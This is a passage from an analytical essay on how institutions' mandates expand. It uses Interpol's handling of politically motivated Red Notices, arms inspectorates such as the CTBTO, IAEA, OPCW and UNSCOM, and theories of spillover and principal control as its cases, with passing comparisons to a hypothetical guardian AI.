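Many cases have both political and criminal elements, since a politician can also commit theft. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how it applies these articles, separates two kinds of offence. Pure political offences, such as treason and espionage, harm only the state, and Interpol refuses them. Relative offences also contain an ordinary crime, and for these Interpol asks whether the political element predominates, a test it adopted in 1951. Reviewers are supposed to look at the alleged facts instead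 of the name of the charge, so a charge of "undermining State security" can pass if the alleged act is a bombing that killed civilians. They also consider who the person is, which country is asking, and what else is happening there.

Interpol's members have narrowed the ban over the years through formal decisions, so these changes were not jurisdiction creep. Their General Assembly opened the network to more terrorism cases in 1984, to genocide and war crimes in 1994, and to charges of belonging to a terrorist organisation in 2004.

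The same guide says that Interpol "does not weigh evidence" or judge guilt, because that is a job for courts. This is reasonable for a body with no judges or investigators, but it means a well-written false accusation can pass the test.

### From a warrant to an arrest

A Red Notice asks police worldwide to find someone and provisionally arrest them, usually so that a country can extradite them. The case of Sean McGovern, a senior member of an Irish crime gang, shows how the system should work:

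1. Ireland wanted McGovern over a murder in Dublin. Its National Central Bureau, the office that each member keeps for Interpol business, asked the General Secretariat in Lyon for a notice.
2. A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists reviews each such request. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, it screens requests with software and political news, and looks more closely at doubtful ones. It may ask another country why it refused to extradite the person.
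3. If the task force approves, the Secretariat publishes the notice to all members. If not, it tells the requesting bureau why.
4. The country where the person is staying decides what to do. Police in Dubai arrested McGovern within an hour of publication in October 2024.
5. That country then decides on extradition. McGovern went back to Dublin and pleaded guilty to directing a criminal organisation.

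Interpol stresses that each country decides for itself whether to act on a notice. That is legally correct, but the United Arab Emirates could not have arrested McGovern without one, and an Interpol (2025) factsheet says that many members treat a Red Notice as a valid request for provisional arrest.

A diffusion bypasses part of this procedure. The national bureau sends it directly to the countries it chooses, and their police receive it by email before the task force has finished its review. The email carries a warning that Interpol has not authorised the request. If the task force later refuses the request, the Secretariat asks the recipients to update their databases.

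Bureaus can also write to each other over Interpol's network, and Interpol does not normally record these messages. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) puts their number in the tens of millions a year. By comparison, there were 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions of all types in 2025, from wanted persons to missing children.

### Political cases with ordinary charges

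In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published reports based on thousands of internal Interpol files from a whistleblower. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* describes two men whom Russia accused of financial crimes.

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a company that made magnesium and rare earths, some of it for military equipment. The Russian state wanted to nationalise the company, and in June 2022 it accused him of helping to misappropriate funds. He fled to France, and Russia sent a diffusion through Interpol asking for his arrest. Pestrikov complained to Interpol's review commission, which removed the request in April 2024, after seven months. It found the Russian information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. While the request was active, he could not rent a flat and had trouble with his bank account,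 according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre and opera director, had run a theatre in Moscow until 2014 and openly called President Vladimir Putin a criminal. Italian police arrested him in Naples in December 2021 because of a Russian diffusion accusing him of fraud at the theatre. He spent 35 days in prison and two more months under house arrest. Interpol eventually treated his case as political and deleted his name.

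Fraud and misappropriation are crimes that Interpol exists to deal with, so neither charge would alert a reviewer. The task force does better when it recognises the target. Between January and April 2024 it blocked fourteen Russian requests, seven of them against the judges and prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Putin. A well-known target may also have a government to object on their behalf, which most theatre directors can't expect. *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project* (Sanguinetti, 2026) reports that Britain asked Interpol to reject any Argentine requests for the arrest of people drilling for oil off the Falkland Islands.

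A person arrested because of a Red Notice may stay in detention even if Interpol quickly withdraws it. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from western China, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a Chinese Red Notice. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that Morocco held him for 43 months, until 2025.

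### How many requests, and how many refusals

Interpol published about 1,200 Red Notices in 2000 and almost 12,000 a year two decades later, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Has Interpol become the long arm of oppressive regimes*. The number fell for a few years after 2017 and then rose again. Bromund's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects* cites Interpol's totals of 15,548 for 2024 and 19,568 for 2025, an increase of almost 26 per cent.

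Refusals have risen too. The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions in 2024, up from 1,598 the year before, as Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* reports. Most of these had nothing to do with politics. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* gives Interpol's breakdown:

| Reason | Refused or cancelled in 2024 |
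|---|---|
| Human rights (Article 2) | 111 |
| Political, military, religious or racial character (Article 3) | 194 |
| Other, such as missing information | 2,157 |

Interpol says only about 5 per cent of Red Notice requests break its rules, and most of those breaches are unrelated to Articles 2 and 3. So the typical request probably concerns an ordinary criminal. But these figures count only the abuses that Interpol caught. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, Article 3 cases rose from 187 in 2017 to a peak of 609 in 2020, then fell to 353 in 2021. By 2024 they had dropped to 194, even though Interpol was publishing more Red Notices than ever. Governments may have been sending fewer political requests, or they may have become better at disguising them.

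The task force also has a heavy workload. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* reports that the task force has 45 staff, so the Red Notices published in 2025 come to about 435 per person, or two every working day. This count excludes refused requests, diffusions, and the old notices that the same team is supposed to recheck.

Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's secretary general, rejected such criticism in *We should set the record straight on Interpol* (Stock, 2023). He wrote that anyone who denies that Interpol treats Red Notices with "the utmost due diligence" is "deliberately ignoring the facts". The staff may well be diligent, but someone with a few hours and a file from Moscow would have had little chance of seeing what was wrong with the case against Lavrenchuk.

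### The commission that hears complaints

A person who finds out about a notice can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), an independent body within the organisation. Many people don't find out until a border guard stops them, because Interpol keeps most notices from the public.

By the mid-2010s there was plenty of evidence of abuse, and a draft resolution by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE (2017), noted several recent cases. In November 2016 Interpol's members adopted a new statute for the CCF at a meeting in Bali. The CCF's decisions now bind Interpol. It now has four months to tell people what data Interpol holds on them and nine months to decide whether to delete it, each counted from when it accepts the request as admissible. Someone who makes the two requests in turn can wait thirteen months even if the CCF meets both deadlines.

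In 2024, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) exceeded its time limit on 70 per cent of requests for access and 30 per cent of requests for deletion, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026). The CCF has blamed its limited resources and the time it spends getting information from the parties, according to ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026). Estlund Law's *Lyon, France* shows its workload growing from five requests from individuals considered at its 1986 session to 975 requests accepted in 2017 and 2,586 in 2024.

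The CCF does rule against governments. JURIST reports that it removed at least 322 notices in 2024. That makes it a real means of appeal, and a much better one than most people on the Security Council's blacklists have had. But it acts after the notice has gone out, and the delay favours the government that sent it. Pestrikov won his case, but by then Russia had kept him from travelling outside France for nearly two years.

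### Special measures against Russia

If a country keeps breaking the rules, Interpol can also check all the country's requests more closely or suspend its right to make them. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Interpol announced that its headquarters would have to approve every Russian notice and diffusion. Three months later it extended the measures to Russian messages.

The leaked files suggest that the measures did not work very well. In February 2023 the Moscow bureau asked its German and Armenian counterparts for information about Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was a journalist in exile. It also obtained details from Turkey about two prominent opponents of Putin, at least one of them while the measures were in force. In January 2025 Interpol's own staff complained of "flagrant violations", including Russian messages about people whose notices Interpol had already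 rejected. Interpol nevertheless quietly dropped some of the measures that year, and Tatlow found that even specialist lawyers were unsure which ones still applied.

Interpol normally keeps such measures secret, and it does not publish the number of Red Notices by country. It argues that confidentiality encourages the affected country to cooperate and keeps the process from becoming political. The first reason is plausible, since Interpol still needs Russian help against ordinary criminals. But a judge in Naples may therefore not know that a request comes from a country under special measures.

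Messages are now harder to check. In November 2024 the General Assembly barred the Secretariat from reading messages that were not copied to it, unless the bureau concerned agrees or the Secretariat learns of a possible breach. In 2025 it placed a similar limit on the CCF. Charlie Magri and Ted Bromund, who work with people challenging notices, point out in EJIL: Talk! that a government whose Red Notice fails can send the same request as a message the next day. Interpol's rules forbid this if the notice was refused under Article 3, but its staff usually won't see the message. Police have legitimate reasons to want private channels, but the members who might misuse the network also voted on how closely anyone may monitor it.

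### Who supplies the facts

Article 3 has banned political work since 1956, and governments have got political cases through without changing its wording. The ban became easier to evade because requests became easy to send, while checking one still takes a person with time and knowledge. Interpol says it set up the task force partly because of political requests that followed the digitisation of the notice system. Evasion is also easier because the main account of the facts comes from the government that wants the arrest.

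A larger staff would help with the first problem but much less with the second. If a file falsely says that a theatre director stole money, a hundred careful lawyers applying Article 3 correctly would still approve it. Governments can therefore misuse an enforcer by giving it false information, even if its rules stay the same and its staff act in good faith. A guardian AI that relied on governments' reports would have the same weakness.

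The most promising remedy is to use information that the requesting government does not control, as Interpol already does for refugees. If another country has recognised someone as a refugee, Interpol will not process a request from the country they fled, so reviewers don't have to decide who is telling the truth about the alleged crime. This rule is simple and leaves little room for argument, but it protects only people who already have refugee status. Hasan did not yet have it when police in Casablanca stopped him on his way to seek asylum in the Netherlands. Some arms inspectorates go further and collect their own evidence, but Interpol has neither the staff nor the authority to do this.

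On 1 December 2026, after a trial of some years, Interpol's members voted unanimously to make permanent the Silver Notice, which countries use to ask each other to trace a suspect's assets. This formal amendment should help recover stolen money. But the London lawyer Ben Keith told Tatlow that a Silver Notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is "easier to get and harder to remove". He expects banks to freeze accounts as soon as they learn of a notice, and he expects removal to take months or years. A government could then use a false fraud charge to ruin an exile without requesting an arrest.

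## Which inspection and verification bodies kept narrow mandates, and why?

Arms inspectorates collect much of their own evidence, so they rely less than Interpol on what an accusing government tells them. Some have also kept narrow mandates for decades. The four compared here range from a monitoring network, which has hardly grown, to a UN inspectorate in Iraq, which lost its credibility after American intelligence used it.

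### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO in Vienna, which was set up to verify the treaty, runs a worldwide network to detect such explosions. Of the 337 facilities planned, 307 are working (CTBTO, 2026). They pick up seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

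The treaty (reprinted in CTBTO, 2023) gives this network very little room to expand its mandate. Verification must be "limited to the subject matter of this Treaty". Countries own and run the stations on their territory. The CTBTO analyses the signals and shares them with every member, but the states make the "final judgements" about what caused an event. If a country breaks the treaty, the members can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the United Nations. Any member can block an amendment to the treaty by voting against it.

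Members could also send up to 40 inspectors to search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, for no more than 130 days. A government that asks for a frivolous inspection may have to pay for the preparations. But these rules have never applied because the treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

The network works fairly well without them. When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, fewer than 60 per cent of the stations were contributing, but governments still had reliable data within hours (CTBTO, 2007).

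A harder case came in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes an American official who put the magnitude at about 2.75. China rejected the charge. The CTBTO at first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a nuclear test, so it would not name a cause. The United States and China would each have welcomed a firmer answer. But the CTBTO's restraint was partly forced on it, because the data were inconclusive.

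The network has gained one clearly new use, which is helping to warn of tsunamis. After the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, the member states approved a trial, which Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* dates to March 2005. The permanent terms are strict. Under CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007), a warning centre needs UNESCO's approval and may not pass the data on or use them for anything but tsunami warning. Some stations also need their host country's permission to take part. The arrangement lapses when the treaty enters into force unless the members renew it.

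The members decided on this growth before it happened, so it was not creep. The CTBTO's staff would like more of it. CTBTO's *Pre-zero draft, Section E* mentions volcanic ash warnings for aircraft and argues that civilian uses give members a better return on their investment. Even this body is under some pressure to expand, but so far that has produced only services that nobody has to accept.

### Inspectors who asked for new powers

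The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly counted the material that governments had declared. They visited Iraq regularly and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in buildings it had not declared. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and the agency uncovered a well-funded programme to build a small nuclear arsenal (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

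The IAEA needed to look for undeclared nuclear work in other countries too. It sorted the measures it wanted by whether its existing agreements allowed them. The agreements let inspectors take swabs for traces of uranium at declared sites, so they began doing it. Short-notice visits to uranium mines and to workshops that make centrifuge parts required new authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol, which each country could accept or refuse. More than 140 countries have since brought it into force.

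The IAEA's mandate grew more cleanly than most of those described so far, but the agency has also had disputes about creep. From 2012, Russia and some other members objected to its staff's plans to tailor inspections to each country, partly because they feared the plans would rely on foreign intelligence.

Asking for consent allows the most worrying countries to refuse. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its basic safeguards obligations. The IAEA cannot punish a breach, and under its statute the Board must report one to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

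Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Another war began in February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation". In November, however, his agency was asking for "incremental steps". Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site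 Access* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the latest quarter.

The IAEA has stayed within its powers throughout this dispute. As a result, it cannot verify what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

### A vote to name the culprits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the Syrian civil war, its investigators could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. From 2015 a joint body of the OPCW and the UN named those responsible, usually the Syrian armed forces. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in November 2017, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that the OPCW's director-general then called the lack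 of anyone to assign blame a "major gap".

In June 2018 Britain and 30 other countries proposed giving the job to the OPCW's own staff. The members defeated five amendments and then adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). Abstentions do not count, so the proposal won 77 per cent of the vote, more than the two-thirds it needed.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, whether or not Syria agreed. It also allowed any member investigating an attack on its own territory to ask for help identifying those responsible.

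Iran argued that the Convention gave the staff no right to assign responsibility. Russia said this was a matter for the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other opponents thought the members would have to amend the Convention first, which requires a majority of all member states to vote in favor and none to vote against. The proposal would have failed both requirements, since only 82 of the 193 member states voted for it and 24 voted against.

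Supporters replied that the members' conference may decide any matter within the scope of the Convention and must promote its purpose. They could also point to a passage in the Convention's verification annex that tells inspectors investigating an attack to report anything that might help identify a weapon's origin. The 2018 decision borrows this wording in directing the staff to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

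The decision passes the earlier test of order because the members voted on it before the staff acted. The dispute is about whether the members were entitled to use that procedure. Supporters had a reasonable case that the organisation already had the power, since reporting where a weapon came from is close to saying who used it. But setting up a team to name culprits goes well beyond passing on what inspectors learn incidentally, so opponents had grounds for calling the decision an amendment made through an easier procedure. The decision was made more openly than most of the expansions described so far, but was less clearly authorised than the Additional Protocol. No court has ruled on it, though in 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to let a similar vote widen the work of the World Health Organization.

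Opponents tried again to block the new work when its funding came to a vote. McLeish reports that 27 members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted in October 2018 for a budget that included the work, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. That was one vote short of the required two-thirds of all 41 members. The full conference passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27. In 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

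### Spies among the inspectors

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to admit it because the Council was acting under Chapter VII, and inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. According to Amorim, who chaired a UN panel on the inspections, UNSCOM accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles, dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions, and exposed a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

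Because Iraq kept hiding things, UNSCOM began to eavesdrop. A *Washington Post* article of January 1999, which Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reproduces, describes how this went:

1. UNSCOM realised that the forces concealing the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and that they used the same coded radio channels for both jobs.
2. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved a plan for inspectors to carry scanners and record the messages. Britain, Israel and the United States decoded them.
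3. In early 1998 UNSCOM decided that carrying the scanners was too dangerous. The United States took over with automatic equipment that sent the messages straight to its National Security Agency.
4. Washington passed on what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy. It kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam.

American officials called the extra material a bonus that did not go beyond UNSCOM's mandate, and Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States. Their defence is reasonable for the scanners of 1996, which helped inspectors understand how Iraq hid its weapons. It is much weaker after 1998, when UNSCOM could no longer tell what its operation was for. Two months later the *Post* went further, reporting that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment without permission, according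 to CBS News.

Time described UNSCOM's "slow slide into espionage". UNSCOM was still looking for weapons, and each step responded to a real problem. The damage came because another government had its own use for the same information.

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and they never returned. Amorim's panel recommended that the UN employ more inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. It also said the relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", so that agencies could give the inspectors information but get none back.

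### Five possible explanations

| | CTBTO | IAEA | OPCW | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Explosions | Nuclear material | Chemicals and their use | Hidden weapons |
| Who judges a breach | Each state | Its Board, made up of states | Member states, but staff name culprits in Syria | The Security Council |
| How its powers can grow | Amendment, which one vote can block | Each country accepts or refuses | Two-thirds vote, in 2018 | Security Council decision |
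| What it needs from states | Money and stations | Money and access | Money and access | Staff, code-breaking and access |
| Power to coerce | None | None | None | Only through other countries' armies |
| What happened | New uses by agreement | Grew by consent | Gained a disputed power | A member state diverted it |

A measurable subject helps keep a mandate narrow, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A laboratory can identify sarin at least as surely as a seismometer can identify an explosion, yet a dispute over the OPCW's mandate began when members asked who had used the sarin. The IAEA needed more power once it had to look for material that nobody had declared, and UNSCOM turned to eavesdropping to find out what Iraq was hiding. The CTBTO has mostly avoided such questions because its treaty leaves them to governments.

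Separating facts from judgment therefore looks more important, and that separation held under pressure in the Chinese case. But the OPCW had the same separation until 2017. It broke down when Russia's veto removed the body that made the judgments, and most voting members preferred to give the job to the OPCW rather than leave it undone. A fact-finding body is more likely to keep to fact-finding if somebody else is able and willing to draw the conclusions.

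Of the five explanations, consent fits the cases best. The best evidence comes from the IAEA, which had practically unlimited access in Iraq but did not claim it anywhere else, instead asking states for access and accepting refusals. The extension that states still dispute is the OPCW's, which its members made without asking Syria. Relying on consent also has the most serious drawbacks of the five, as the bombed sites in Iran show.

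Dependence on members stops a body from expanding alone, because governments can withhold money, as they nearly did at the OPCW, or evidence. In August 2019 several Russian stations in the CTBTO's network stopped sending data shortly after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. But UNSCOM depended on its members for inspectors and code-breakers, which let one of them take over part of its work. Dependence seems fairly safe when many governments provide the money, but risky when a single government provides something nobody else can supply.

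### Would they have stayed narrow with an army?

The mandates of the CTBTO and the IAEA may have stayed narrow mainly because neither body can force anyone to do anything. Nobody gains much by taking control of a body like the CTBTO, which mainly reports tremors. Governments may also have agreed to such bodies only because the bodies were weak. If so, we can learn little from their record about an enforcer that can destroy an army's weapons.

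Weakness alone does not keep a body's mandate narrow. The European Court of Human Rights has no police, yet it found a duty to cut emissions in a treaty that does not mention the climate. The OPCW's mandate also grew, though it has no troops. So the design of the CTBTO and the IAEA probably helped keep their mandates narrow. This only partly answers the objection that they stayed narrow because they are weak, since it doesn't show that the same design would restrain a body that could use force.

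That would take a powerful body that stayed narrow, and none of these four is one. UNSCOM came closest to having coercive power, and it fared worst. A better candidate is its successor, UNMOVIC, which the Security Council created in December 1999. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNMOVIC could not at first share classified information with intelligence agencies. From November 2002 it inspected Iraq with rights as broad as UNSCOM's, while an American army gathered nearby. It made Iraq destroy dozens of missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, and it did not claim to have found the banned stockpiles that the US government insisted were there. But the inspections lasted less than four months, and UNMOVIC did not control the army. The United States invaded in March 2003 without waiting for the inspectors to finish.

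Many domestic inspectors have kept narrow mandates. A food inspector can close a restaurant but doesn't go on to regulate unrelated matters, such as the chef's politics. Restaurant owners can appeal to a court, and the police answer to the government rather than to the inspector. Such inspectors have coercive power over the people they inspect but very little over the institutions that supervise them, whereas a guardian AI would be stronger than its supervisors.

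## What causes limited mandates to expand?

Most of the bodies described so far had several reasons to expand, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Comparing the bodies helps a little, especially when some of them stayed fairly narrow. In the table, a cause is "strong" if it clearly pushed the body towards wider work and "weak" if its part was minor or doubtful. "Use by outsiders" includes use by a single member government for its own ends.

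| Cause | Congress | Security Council | EU | Strasbourg court | US agencies | Interpol | IAEA | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-textured terms | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Goal-defined powers | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Spillover | Strong | Weak | Strong | Absent | Strong | Absent | Strong | Absent |
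| Crisis | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Absent | Strong | Weak |
| Precedent | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Demand from the principals | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| The body's own interests | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Costly correction | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
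| Use by outsiders | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak | Strong | Weak | Absent |

These ratings are rough judgements made with the outcomes already known, and eight cases are too few to separate the effects of nine causes. The IAEA column is still informative because the agency waited for permission to expand, even though crisis, spillover and demand from its members all pushed it strongly towards wider work.

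The first five bodies had mandates that contained an open-textured term or defined a power by its goal, so their work could grow without any change to the text. They were also hard to rein in afterwards. The other three bodies differed in both respects.

The body's own interests never rate above weak as a cause of expansion. This may understate their influence, because judgments and resolutions give legal reasons and officials rarely write that they want a larger department.

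### How one task leads to another

Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied European integration in the 1950s, argued that solving one problem across borders tends to create others. This leads to spillover, the pressure to regulate a second field because the first cannot be managed well without it. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) build on the idea in *A Theory of International Organization*. If the idea is right, organisations should expand into neighbouring fields, most where policies are closely connected and hardly at all where a body's problem can be handled separately.

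Police training shows how a limited mandate can expand. The UN and the EU have trained police in countries they hoped to make more democratic. A professional police force needs courts and prisons, the courts need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law, so a training course can grow into a plan to rebuild a country's legal system.

The example comes from Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, which attributes expansion more to officials than to the problems they face. Almost everything is connected to everything else, so somebody has to decide which connections to act on. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, works on whatever its staff consider "macro-critical", meaning important to the economy as a whole. "The challenge is knowing when to stop", according to an Australian Treasury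 paper quoted in Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026).

Barnett and Finnemore start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which people defer to officials who apply impersonal rules and know the subject better than anyone else. Because these officials seem neutral, people tend to accept their description of the problem. International officials have helped widen the meaning of "security", for instance, from safety against foreign armies to the safety of individuals from poverty or their own governments. Once people accept the wider meaning, intervening in a country's internal affairs looks like part of the officials' job. The theory predicts that staff will expand their mandate by redefining problems, even when no government has asked them to.

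The same article describes how exceptions turn into routine, an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. An organisation bends a rule once, after careful thought. Nothing goes wrong, so it bends the rule again, and eventually new staff don't know that doing so was ever an exception. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that this happened at the UN refugee agency. Before 1980 the agency insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and in safety. Later it began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as building peace, and involuntary returns became more common. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study that had tested the idea on an international organisation, so the refugee agency's case is more an illustration than evidence.

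Many officials at NATO and the OSCE, Europe's main security forum, opposed the expansion of their own organisations in the 1990s, which is a reason to doubt the older theory that bureaucrats mainly want larger budgets.

Their theory fits organisations with a large staff better than it fits the Security Council, where governments cast the votes. In 1977 the Council named South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat, although they write that it came to classify human rights abuses there as security threats. Expertise may also matter less than they suggest. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* describes how officials at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, moved into bioethics with no relevant expertise of their own by bringing in outside experts. The article adds that officials can do this only when governments aren't deadlocked on the subject.

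### Why the principals don't stop it

Governments created these organisations and could in principle rein them in. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, gives four reasons why their control slips:

- **Short horizons.** Leaders care more about the next election than about what a treaty will do to their successors.
- **Unintended consequences.** Policies interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and the more policies there are, the more often this happens.
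- **Changed preferences.** New governments inherit arrangements that they would not have chosen.
- **Sunk costs.** Firms and citizens make long-term plans around the existing rules, so reversing them becomes steadily more expensive.

Pierson therefore expects governments to look firmly in charge at any one negotiation but to have much less control across several decades. His account also allows the parties' preferences to change, whereas the model behind the gridlock interval treats them as fixed. If sunk costs grow, parties that once wanted a correction may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

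The central body doesn't always grow when founders lose control of an institution. The founders of Canada wanted a strong central government and left the provinces some duties that seemed trivial at the time. Those duties became very important once governments took on social policy and economic management, and by Pierson's account Canada is now less centralised than the United States. His theory therefore explains why founders lose control of mandates better than it explains why mandates grow.

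The economic historian Robert Higgs emphasized emergencies more. In what he called the ratchet effect, government expands quickly during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old size. According to Econlib, an economics website, much of the American government's wartime growth was reversed, but some powers remained in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also changed people's ideas about what government should do, which made later growth easier.

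The theory predicts growth in steps, each followed by a partial retreat. This fits the 1917 wartime law that American presidents were still stretching sixty years later, and the Security Council resolutions that created permanent laws on terrorism. It fits the CDC's eviction ban less well, since the Supreme Court ended the ban while the pandemic was still going on. Unlike the ban, the Council's resolutions had no end date and needed no renewal. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because American government grew throughout the twentieth century and some of the growth that remained after each crisis might have happened anyway.

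### Do governments get the growth they want?

All these theories assume that the principals lose some control. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik took nearly the opposite view of the European Union. In a passage that Pierson quotes, he wrote that governments accept its institutional structure "only insofar as it strengthens, rather than weakens, their control over domestic affairs". On this account, an organisation grows when powerful governments bargain to let it, and what looks like creep is often something they wanted but preferred not to defend at home. Growth should stop when they object and reverse when they change their minds.

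A good deal of evidence supports this theory. Most of the laws that critics call EU competence creep passed with the votes of most governments, and the Security Council cannot act if a permanent member vetoes the decision. But Pierson complains that the theory is too easy to defend, because once the outcome is known, one can almost always think of preferences that would explain it.

A fairer test would measure what governments want separately from what the organisation does. Liu attempts this with 630,500 job advertisements from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024. A language model sorted the advertisements by subject to show what work each organisation was hiring for. Liu treats the member with the largest economy as an organisation's main principal, and uses that country's UN speeches to judge whether it had begun to care more about an issue.

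Around the 2015 Paris climate negotiations, the share of climate work rose by about 14 percentage points within a year in organisations whose original mandate wasn't climate but whose main principal was paying more attention to it. Similar organisations with less interested principals showed no such change. After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2016, the climate share of new jobs fell by about 26 percentage points in development organisations where the United States was the largest economy.

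Governments did not seem to be driving the expansion, at least through funding. Liu compared the job data with contributions that governments had earmarked for particular purposes and found that more money for climate work did not lead to more climate hiring the following year. In interviews, senior staff said they started such work themselves, in fields where they expected the main principal's support. One said that in years without a financial crisis the IMF's leaders "need to look for other things to do". Staff can also misjudge how far they may go. American officials under both Joe Biden and Trump told the IMF to return to its core work.

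This is probably the best evidence for a middle position, in which officials start the expansion and powerful governments decide where it can go. But across all organisations led by the United States, climate work fell by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Liu finds a similar pattern for work on AI and telecommunications after the release of ChatGPT, but that result depends on classifying the United States, China and Indonesia as uninterested in global AI governance, although all three had mentioned AI in their speeches. Liu gives reasons for this classification, but it is a judgement call.

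Hiring is unusually easy to reverse, so the fall in climate hiring is only weak evidence against the ratchet effect. An organisation can stop advertising for climate economists next month, whereas undoing *Wickard v. Filburn* would take a new Supreme Court majority or a constitutional amendment. Moravcsik's theory should work best where expansion is easy to reverse, and Pierson's where it is hard.

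### How common is expansion?

The famous cases of mandate expansion are a biased sample, because people rarely write about institutions whose mandates stayed the same. To estimate how often mandates expand, researchers need a sample of institutions that they did not choose because their mandates grew.

Hooghe and colleagues followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010, including defunct ones such as Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. For each year, they recorded which of 25 policy areas each organisation was responsible for. They also used founding documents to classify the organisations as general-purpose or task-specific. General-purpose organisations, such as the EU, have open-ended aims like "an ever closer union", while task-specific ones have a fairly precise job.

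| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
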